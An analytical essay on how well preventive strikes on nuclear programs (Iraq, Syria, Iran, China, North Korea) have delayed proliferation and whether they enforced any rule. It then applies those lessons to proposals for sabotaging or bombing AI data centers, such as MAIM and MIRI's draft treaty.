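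The Allies needed about two years to shut down one heavy water factory, even though they knew where it was, had local helpers and were already at war with Germany, which controlled it. Germany ended the war without a working reactor. But it had spent far less on its nuclear program than the United States did, so it might not have built a bomb even with all the heavy water it wanted.

Allied bombing did less lasting harm to German industry as a whole than it appeared to. A postwar American survey, which Eisenstadt quotes, found that workers could often dig heavy machine tools out of the rubble and reuse them, and that oil plants "knocked out completely" were producing again within weeks. Centrifuges are much more fragile, but the workshops that make them rely on the sort of machine tools that survived in Germany.

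### Strikes that governments considered but did not make

American officials spent several years considering how to stop China from getting its first bomb. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes a huge intelligence effort under President Kennedy. His advisers considered bombing and covert raids, and discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). One option was tactical nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that in 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a strike. American officials also raised the idea with the Soviet Union, which wasn't interested. The United States held back, partly because of the military burden, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

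Some fears of a Chinese bomb were extreme. A Pentagon report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* said the United States would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever serious conflict with China threatened. By contrast, a State Department study of October 1963 described a Chinese bomb as a deterrent against attacks on China's territory, according to the National Security Archive. China has had nuclear weapons for 62 years and has never used one. If the United States had bombed the program in 1964 and delayed it by a decade, officials could have claimed they had prevented a catastrophe, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

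In 1994 the US defense secretary, William Perry, urged President Clinton to bomb North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon. He warned that in two or three years the country would be "producing bombs at the rate of a dozen a year". A deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for a time, and North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006. Those twelve years compare well with most estimates of how long a strike delays a program, but North Korea still got nuclear weapons. A strike might have prevented that, or it might have started a war.

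Governments also considered attacking Israel, Pakistan, India and South Africa before those countries had nuclear weapons. India's prime minister approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. With China and North Korea, that makes six countries where such attacks were considered but not carried out. All six built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed its own. Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked, and as far as anyone knows, none of them has built a nuclear weapon.

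### Why six out of six proves little

This comparison is weaker evidence for bombing than it looks, because other events explain much of the difference. Germany and Iraq lost wars and Syria fell into civil war, while Iran's program isn't over. The six countries left alone were also different to begin with. A strong army, a powerful ally or a program spread over many sites makes a country harder to attack, and often also helps it build a bomb.

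Attackers choose easy targets and easy moments. The nuclear programs of Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one facility. By June 2025 Iran's air defenses were "in shambles", according to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*. If past strikes delayed programs by a few years, a strike on a harder target, or at a worse time, would probably achieve less. The record is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because attackers tend to pick the governments they fear most, and those may be unusually determined to rebuild.

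The strength of this selection is hard to measure. Fuhrmann thinks that the number of sites and the likely cost affect decisions to attack, but he acknowledges that many such factors were not statistically significant in his analysis with Kreps. With so few attacks to analyze, that is only weak evidence that these factors don't matter. President George W. Bush thought his air force could destroy Al Kibar with "no sweat", but he refused to attack because he expected political "blowback".

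Strikes can have successes and failures that no dataset records. A government might never start a weapons program because it fears being bombed. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested that the June 2025 strikes may have deterred other countries in this way. Another government might decide it needs a bomb after seeing someone else's reactor bombed, or might move its plants underground where nobody finds them.

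*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) found that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from major attacks, and that from 2023 to 2025 its security got worse as its capability grew. Another government might conclude from Iran's experience that it should stay well away from a bomb, or that it should finish building one quickly and in secret.

### The preventive war paradox

A strike can succeed militarily and still make the attacker less safe. Silverstone (2016) describes this paradox in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, arguing that governments judge preventive attacks by how much they destroy rather than by whether they make the attacker safer. An attack weakens the target for a while but gives it a reason to rearm and take revenge, and other countries may begin to see the attacker as the danger.

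His main example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. In 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany four years earlier. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, expected France to be ready for another war by 1877 and calculated that waiting would cost 100,000 more German lives. Bismarck did not dispute that Germany would win, but he refused to attack because he thought Russia, Austria and Britain would then unite against Germany. In 1887 he resisted a similar plan to attack Russia. He compared preventive war to "committing suicide for fear of death".

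Bismarck may have been right, but his restraint can't prove the paradox, because Germany didn't attack and nobody knows what an attack would have led to. Germany ended up fighting France and Russia in 1914 anyway. Other countries also don't always turn on the attacker, and few leaders condemned Israel for bombing Al Kibar.

The evidence is better on how the target reacts. Iraq's nuclear effort grew enormously after the Osirak raid. Iran responded to sabotage and killings, many of them attributed to Israel, by expanding its program. According to Eisenstadt, it raised enrichment to 20% after its chief nuclear scientist was killed in November 2020. After an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, it began enriching to 60% and replaced damaged centrifuges with better ones. After a drone attack on a centrifuge factory that June, it moved production underground and refused to repair the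 inspectors' damaged cameras. Iran had other reasons to expand, since the United States had left the nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018. But it was responding to sabotage when it began making the 60% uranium that so worried the attackers in 2025.

Robert Gates, the US defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, thought bombing Iran would delay its nuclear program by only one or two years. In a 2007 memo to President Bush, he wrote that it would "guarantee that the Iranians will develop nuclear weapons, and seek revenge". Nearly 18 months after the first strikes, there is no confirmed sign of an Iranian bomb, so "guarantee" looks too strong, but it is too early to say he was wrong that bombing would make an Iranian bomb more likely.

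Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's response to Osirak, suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it. A state that can already make its own fissile material has the skills to rebuild and has invested too much to give up, so an attack may speed up its program. A state halfway to that point could respond in either way. Syria and Iraq fit this reasonably well if Iraq in 1981 counts as halfway. Iran is at the advanced end, where she expected an attack to do the most harm, but so far it hasn't confirmed her prediction.

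If she is right, the best time to strike is early. *Attacking the Atom* reached the same conclusion from the historical cases, and Kreps and Fuhrmann pointed out that an early strike is also the hardest to justify, because the threat is still distant. Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, tried to identify when an attack would be a last resort. An attacker can't wait until the other side has tested a bomb, and acting just before the target has enough material for one would require near-perfect intelligence. He concluded that there is probably no clear point of last resort, and that governments still have to decide when to treat an attack as one.

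### What is a delay worth?

Defenders of preventive strikes reply that a delay can be enough, because governments fall, suppliers back out and leaders change their priorities. Eisenstadt says that events like the 1991 Gulf War and Syria's civil war were unforeseeable, but that Israel's strikes created the conditions in which those events could matter. Losing suppliers matters less, though, to a country like Iran that makes its own centrifuges.

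How much this argument is worth depends on how often such events happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that something unconnected with the strike ends the program for good. The chance that it happens during a delay of d years is

1 − 0.95^d

which is about 10% for two years and 26% for six. Two years is the upper end of Eisenstadt's estimate for centrifuges, and six is the middle of his range for a reactor.

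The strike might also make the government more determined to build a bomb. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of eventually building one if nobody attacks it. A two-year delay lowers that to about 45% if the attack doesn't change the government's determination. But if the attack increases its determination so much that its chance would have been above 55% without the delay, the strike makes a bomb more likely overall. With a six-year delay, that threshold rises to 68%. So even a little provocation can cancel the benefit of a short delay, but cancelling the benefit of a long one takes more. This favors striking a lone reactor over striking a centrifuge program.

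The 5% is a guess, and an unforeseen event can also make things worse. Eisenstadt warned that Ali Khamenei's successor as Iran's supreme leader might want a bomb to secure his position. He also stressed that the attackers need a plan for using the time they gain.

### Striking again and again

Attackers can try to extend a short delay by bombing whatever the other side rebuilds. Eisenstadt expected an attack on Iran to begin a long campaign of this kind, combining strikes with sabotage, which he calls "mowing the grass."

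A simple model shows how demanding this is. Suppose the attackers want to hold a program back for T years, each strike buys d years, and they have a probability p of finding each rebuilt site in time. They need T/d strikes, and the chance that they find every site is

P = p^(T/d)

If each strike delays a program by two years, delaying it by twenty years takes ten strikes. If the attackers have a 90% chance of finding each site, they have only a 35% chance of finding all ten. If they already know where the first site is, that chance rises to 39%.

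| Each strike buys | Strikes in 20 years | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 years | 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 years | 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 years | 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% | 98% |

If each strike delays the program by two years, the attackers need about a 99% chance of finding each site to have a 90% chance of finding them all over 20 years. With a 90% chance per site, they would still delay the program by an average of nearly 12 years, even if the first site they miss ends the delay at once.

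In the model, each search is independent of the others. In practice, one well-placed spy might reveal many sites, or the attackers might lose the spy and find nothing. If the searches all succeeded or failed together, the chance of finding every site would be 90% instead of 35%.

The 35% figure also assumes that the target never gets better at hiding its sites. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, says that Iran may hide and disperse its program further if its government survives. If the chance of finding a site starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points with each site, the attackers have less than a 2% chance of finding all ten. They also have to destroy the sites they find, which can be harder than finding them, as it was at Fordow. Even if the target never gets better at hiding, a 90% chance of destroying each site found lowers the overall chance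 of success from 35% to 12%.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. The attackers may find a missed site before it produces a bomb. Outside events can also end the program before the twenty years are up. If the chance of that is 5% each year, as before, the attackers' overall chance of success rises from 35% to about 53%.

The delay from each strike would also vary. If the target still has a hidden stock of enriched uranium, a later strike on its centrifuges may delay the program by months instead of years.

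The United States and Israel went back to war with Iran about eight months after the June 2025 strikes. They did not wait for Iran to rebuild, so the interval is weak evidence of how long the first strikes would have delayed its program. If attacks were needed that often, twenty years would take thirty rounds, and the chance of finding everything in every round would be 4%. The second round also showed that a follow-up can become a much longer war. Eisenstadt warned that a disappointing first strike would make later ones harder to justify at home, and a twenty-year campaign would have to continue through five American presidential terms.

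## Were these strikes the enforcement of a rule?

A government deciding whether to cooperate with nuclear inspectors will want to know why Israel and the United States bombed other countries' nuclear facilities. Following the rules will help keep it safe if the two countries attack only governments that break them, but not if they attack whichever programs they fear.

The use of force counts as enforcement only if the target could know the rule in advance, someone other than the attacker found that the target broke it, the attacker had the authority to use force, and the target could escape punishment by returning to compliance. Only the disarmament of Iraq after 1991 came close to meeting all four conditions.

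| Case | Rule known in advance | Finding of breach | Authority to use force | Way back to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Treaty rules, yes; Israel's own rule, not formally | None | None | None |
| Disarmament of Iraq, from April 1991 | Yes | July 1991, during inspections | Security Council | Yes, on paper |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Yes | 2011, after the attack | None | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes | The day before the attack | None | Yes, but Israel attacked the next day |
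| Iran, February 2026 | Yes | Eight months before the attack | None | Yes, with talks under way |

### Osirak and the Begin doctrine

In 1981 Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had not found it in breach. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council noted the agency's view that inspectors had applied safeguards satisfactorily. The Council condemned Israel's raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. It considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel, which had not joined the treaty, to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor.

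The Security Council declared that bombing a safeguarded reactor was illegal, but Israel faced no lasting penalty for doing it. Israel has not compensated Iraq or placed its own reactor at Dimona under safeguards. Yadlin, who flew on the raid, wrote for INSS that the international response was fairly moderate and the sanctions were brief.

Israel had its own rule, which became known as the Begin doctrine. Ford describes it as a standing order that no hostile neighbor may build a reactor that threatens Israel's survival. Yadlin calls the doctrine unofficial and gives a broader version, which covers any country that calls for Israel's destruction and could develop nuclear weapons to use against it. Only the broader version fits Iran, because Iran is not Israel's neighbor and relied on centrifuges.

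A declared policy like this tells enemies what to expect, but whether a country breaks the rule depends on its relations with Israel as well as on what it builds. Two countries could build identical reactors under identical safeguards, and only the one hostile to Israel would be in breach. Israel also decides for itself when a program has become a threat, so a hostile government could be sure of complying only by making peace with Israel or giving up nuclear technology, even though Resolution 487 recognized every state's right to peaceful nuclear work.

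### Syria: a breach found nearly four years late

Syria's breach was the clearest, because its safeguards agreement obliged it to declare the reactor at Al Kibar. But the IAEA's board didn't find Syria in breach until June 2011, partly because neither Israel nor the United States told the agency about the building while it was standing. If they had, inspectors could have asked to see it, and the board could have ruled on Syria's response, whether it opened the site or refused. Israel reasonably feared that the reactor would start up soon, but bombing it meant that Syria never got a chance to comply.

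Hardly any government protested Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor, and Yadlin calls the foreign reaction supportive. Among the reasons he gives are that North Korea had supplied the reactor, that Syria had hidden it from the IAEA, and that Israel informed its main allies but did not claim responsibility. Other governments may have accepted the raid because Syria was cheating, or they may simply have had no need to comment on an attack that nobody had acknowledged.

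Staying silent about a strike is also an odd way to enforce a rule. A government with its own secret reactor could guess what had happened, but most others had no official account of what Syria had done wrong until April 2008.

### Iraq under Resolution 687

Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, set known rules for Iraq and gave the inspectors a Security Council mandate, backed by sanctions and the threat of force. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement that July. Iraq also had a way to end the ban on its oil exports, which the Council promised to lift after Iraq disarmed.

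The bombing in January and February 1991 was different because the UN Security Council had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, not to punish it for a nuclear program that was still mostly unknown.

Even Resolution 687 did not give Iraq a reliable way to return to good standing. Saddam's years of lying helped bring on the 2003 invasion, but he had stopped building a bomb long before, and stopping did not save his government. Muammar Qaddafi handed over Libya's centrifuges, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. That war had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but other governments could reasonably notice that he no longer had a way to get them.

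### Iran: a finding on Thursday, an attack on Friday

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, as MyJoyOnline reported. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), says that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and names three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The board added that inspectors could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council.

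The resolution also required Iran to explain uranium traces at two undeclared sites, disclose the current location of the missing material or contaminated equipment, and give inspectors whatever information and access they needed. If inspectors could verify Iran's answers, the board would no longer need to act. Israel attacked the morning after the board put off its formal report to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States.

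The finding didn't give Israel permission to attack. Under the IAEA's statute, the board can report a breach to the Security Council and cut off the agency's help, but it can't authorize force.

The breach also didn't match the targets, since it mostly concerned old, undeclared work and Israel bombed declared plants. The board noted serious concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium but did not find that producing this uranium broke the safeguards agreement.

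The board had already passed five resolutions since 2020 asking Iran to cooperate on the same issues, so Iran can't fairly complain that it had only a day to comply with the sixth. It did not comply with that one. According to DW, Iran presented its new enrichment site and the better centrifuges for Fordow as its answer, saying it had "no choice but to respond".

The formal procedure continued after the bombing. In June 2026 the board voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, that Iran had still not remedied its breach, according to the IAEA. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This was 15 months after the original finding, and by then the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran twice.

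Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Russia and China did not always protect Iran, though. After the board referred Iran in 2006, the Council passed six resolutions in four years, which ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The veto is still a serious argument for acting without the Council, since a rule that only the Council may enforce would do little if two of its members always protected the offender. But Israel did not ask the Council to authorize force in June 2025, so the veto can't be why it lacked permission.

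The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those resolutions. They came back into force later in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), although Russia and China dispute this. The case that Iran was breaking a rule was stronger in February 2026 than in June 2025, because the Council had again ordered it to stop enriching uranium. But the old resolutions provided for sanctions, not bombing, and there was no confirmed sign that Iran was enriching any.

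### Are nuclear plants off limits?

The attackers may also have broken a rule. In 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's General Conference, where all member states can vote, passed resolutions on armed attacks against nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes". As the IAEA quotes them, any such attack "constitutes a violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter". Grossi cited both resolutions on the day Israel attacked Iran, but went further, saying that nobody should attack a nuclear facility under any circumstances.

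The resolutions are not binding as a treaty is, and they don't specify who decides whether a plant is peaceful. An undeclared reactor like Al Kibar has a weak claim to protection. Fordow and Natanz are harder cases. The board had just said it lacked assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful, which the attackers could cite, but a lack of assurance isn't proof of a weapons purpose. If it were enough to remove protection, any country with unresolved questions about its nuclear program could lawfully be a target.

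The ban has not had much effect in wartime either. In January 1991, four months after the second resolution, American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha, which housed two research reactors under safeguards.

### The self-defense argument

The attackers mainly justified their strikes as self-defense rather than as enforcement of the treaty. Israel defended the Osirak raid this way, and in June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

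Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defense. On the strictest reading of the law, it has to wait until an attack has begun. Others accept Webster's test, which allows force against an attack that is about to happen. None of the strikes on nuclear sites clearly passes that test, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no bomb and there is no public evidence that any of them had decided to use one.

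Some lawyers therefore argue that nuclear weapons call for a looser test, in which a state may act at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack itself is years away. This fits reactors fairly well, because bombing one after start-up risks spreading fallout. But the last chance to destroy a reactor isn't necessarily the last chance to prevent a nuclear attack, since diplomacy, inspections and deterrence would still be available. The argument is even weaker for Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, when Israel faced no start-up deadline.

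Another argument is that Israel and Iran were already at war. They had struck each other directly in 2024, so the June 2025 attack could count as a new round of the same conflict, which would not need a new imminent threat to justify it. This argument is weakened by the months without direct strikes in between. If an exchange of missiles one year justifies a large attack the next, the two countries could lawfully attack each other for as long as they stayed enemies.

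Commentators are just as divided over particular attacks. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* sides with the attackers in the 2026 war, while the Arms Control Association calls the June 2025 strikes illegal.

Even if the self-defense argument succeeds, it doesn't make the strikes enforcement, because a state defending itself doesn't need permission from the IAEA or the UN Security Council, or a finding that the target broke a treaty. Under this argument, a country that follows every safeguards rule could still be a lawful target if its enemy feared it enough. Israel could have made the same argument for striking Osirak whether or not Iraq's safeguards records were accurate.

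### When does the threat of attack encourage compliance?

Bombing gives governments a reason to obey only if obeying makes them less likely to be attacked. Suppose a government would lose L in an attack and would gain G by breaking the rules. If p is the chance of an attack when it breaks the rules and q is the chance when it keeps them, fear of attack is enough to make it comply when

(p − q) · L > G

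So the gap between a rule-breaker's chance of being attacked and everyone else's matters, not how often attacks happen. If those chances are 60% and 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If they are 30% and zero, the gap is 30 points, even though rule-breakers are attacked half as often.

The raid on Osirak weakened the incentive to follow nuclear safeguards rules, because Iraq was under safeguards and had not been found in breach of them. The raid on Al Kibar strengthened that incentive, at least for governments that expected to get caught breaking the rules. Iran is a mixed case, since it was in breach, but the attackers bombed plants that it had declared.

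Most countries face almost no risk of attack while they comply. Brazil, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants under safeguards, and nobody threatens to bomb them. The problem arises for governments with a powerful enemy that may attack whether or not they comply, and these governments are also the most likely to want a bomb.

Such a government may try to reduce its risk by hiding its program or burying it. Ford wrote in 2005 that the Osirak raid had led states to harden and duplicate their facilities and had produced a "near universal emphasis on denial and deception". Yadlin agrees that Israel's enemies learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria. Hiding is weak evidence that states learned from the raids, because a state cheating on a treaty would hide its work from inspectors even if no reactor had ever been bombed. Burying a facility is better evidence, because the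 main use of eighty meters of rock is to stop bombs. It does little to stop an inspector who is allowed inside.

### How Iran explained its refusal

Iran's letters to the IAEA show how a bombed government can argue against inspections while staying in the treaty. According to the IAEA, Iran said in its reply of 2 February 2026 that applying safeguards normally would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The agency says Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and in June 2026 the board repeated that no state can do so alone.

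Iranian officials also blame the attacks for the breach itself. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In November Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the original finding, which came before them and concerned years of obstruction. They more plausibly explain the loss of access to Fordow and Natanz, which began with the bombing.

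Votes by the IAEA board, as well as bombing, made Iran less cooperative. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that this happened after a vote in June 2025, before any bombs fell, and again that November, when a resolution prompted Iran to cancel its inspection agreement. Iran might therefore have restricted inspectors even without a war, though probably not so completely.

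Najafi told the board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States and its European allies replied in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, Murphy reported. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had meanwhile said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. An agreement wouldn't remove the rubble, but it could make another attack less likely, so his offer fits the security explanation better than Najafi's claim. It also suggests that Iran now treats inspections as something to trade.

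That was already visible in June, after the preliminary peace deal. Grossi said the deal required Iran to let his inspectors in, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

### Would Iran leave the treaty?

Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would end Iran's legal duty to accept inspections under it. By early December 2026 Iran had not left, but its politicians were discussing withdrawal more openly. Eleven days after the referral to the Security Council, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill. In November a senior member of parliament questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the attacks, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in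 Iran* (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so the phrase "national demand" is better evidence of what officials want foreigners to hear than of public opinion. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) also describes an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power.

On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered several bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), he said parliament could act urgently once the country's leadership agreed. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said earlier that Iran might leave the treaty if the war resumed.

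Rezaei's condition makes withdrawal sound like a threat meant to deter another attack, a purpose it could no longer serve once Iran had withdrawn. Iran would also have to give three months' notice, and during that time the United States and Israel could cite the notice as evidence that Iran intended to build a bomb.

Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors see little besides the power station at Bushehr, and the Security Council is unlikely to impose new penalties. In the 1980s, Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the treaty and deceive the inspectors. Iran has also stayed in, but it has openly refused to let inspectors see the bombed sites.

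## Who proposes force against AI data centers, and does the reasoning hold?

The writers who want governments to be ready to attack AI data centers fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They think it could escape human control and kill everyone, or let the country that builds it first dominate the rest. Some want states to agree on a ban and use force against anyone who defies it. Others expect rival powers to sabotage each other's projects without any agreement.

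### Force to back up a ban

The best-known proposal is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called on governments to agree to end all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

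People often describe the strike proposed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* as punishment for breaking a treaty, but a commenter in an online discussion of the article pointed out that the country in its example hasn't signed one. Iraq, Syria and Iran had at least joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by four people at MIRI, works out a similar idea in detail. Its draft treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored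 facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft's Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could act on credible evidence that a state, signatory or not, was working toward superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A council, at first just the United States and China, would review each attack afterward.

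Using force under Article XII against a member state would be closer to enforcement than the Israeli and American strikes were, because the member would have agreed to the rule and would know how to make the attack stop. But the attacker would still judge the evidence itself, whereas inspectors in Iraq after 1991 worked under a Security Council mandate. Against a non-member, Article XII looks more like the Begin doctrine backed by a coalition, because the non-member would not have agreed to the rule or promised not to retaliate.

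The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American-led bombing of Iraq in December 1998. They say that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it works. That caution is justified, because both attacks led to inspectors losing access, in Iraq for nearly four years. The draft relies on inspectors inside data centers, so a strike, its last resort, could cut off its main source of information.

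### Sabotage between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to get superintelligence for itself alone should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and that this may deter it from trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and threats against other assets.

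Under MAIM, each state acts when it feels threatened, as Israel did in 1981 and 2007, without needing a treaty or a finding that anyone broke one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). But under MAIM each side can attack the other's projects, whereas Iraq could do little to Israel's reactor.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that great powers will behave this way, and argue that governments should make the arrangement more stable, for example through inspections. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months,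 and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true, even though each step is more likely than not.

### Can rivals see what a data center is doing?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI projects are easy to watch. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge buildings that give off a lot of heat. Most AI companies also have poor security, and intelligence agencies readily spy on rivals.

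Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built with far less infrastructure than its American rivals. A government could also overestimate a rival. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence.

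The nuclear cases support Arnold's argument. American analysts had satellite images of the building at Al Kibar for a year or more before photographs from inside showed that it was a reactor. A data center is harder to interpret, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Rivals can probably find the largest data centers, but they would need a source inside to know what the chips are being used for.

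Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters want them. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft treaty, points out a circular problem. States would threaten sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when a rival has done something that calls for sabotage. They could threaten unrelated targets instead, which would be closer to blackmail.

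Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a good answer if governments would attack each other's projects anyway. If they wouldn't, encouraging them to prepare such attacks makes an intelligence error more likely to start a war.

### Would the damage be enough to deter anyone?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept going, but more slowly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could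 hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threatened state may have little to lose by continuing its AI project, since it would lose the project whether it gave in or was attacked.

A simple model shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Suppose a state that keeps going gains V if the sabotage fails and loses C if it succeeds, compared with giving up at the start. If f is the chance that the sabotage fails, keeping going pays on average when

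f · V > (1 − f) · C

If leaders value world dominance at 20 times what they would lose in an attack, the threat of sabotage deters them only if sabotage works more than 95% of the time. A lower success rate might deter leaders who dislike risk, as Abecassis acknowledges. But if they fear that a rival will dominate them, giving up the pursuit of dominance also looks risky.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. The other side would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, it would at least reveal its intentions. These are reasons to expect a slower race, but they don't show that a determined government would give up. Iran responded to sabotage of its nuclear sites by enriching uranium to 60%.

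### What would the red line be?

In 1981 and again in 2007, Israel could judge how long it could wait to strike by when the reactor was due to start up. AI training has no equivalent to loading fuel, so a government would have to choose some other point at which to act, and the proposals include several.

| Possible red line | What a rival would need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips, or gathering many in one place | Where the chips and factories are | So early that an attack is hard to justify |
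| A training run above a set size | What the chips are doing, and for how long | Better algorithms make the limit out of date |
| A dangerous ability, such as expert-level virology | Test results for an unreleased model | Developers can't predict it, and it can improve after training |
| AI doing AI research without people | How much of the work people still do | Comes gradually, and perhaps too late |

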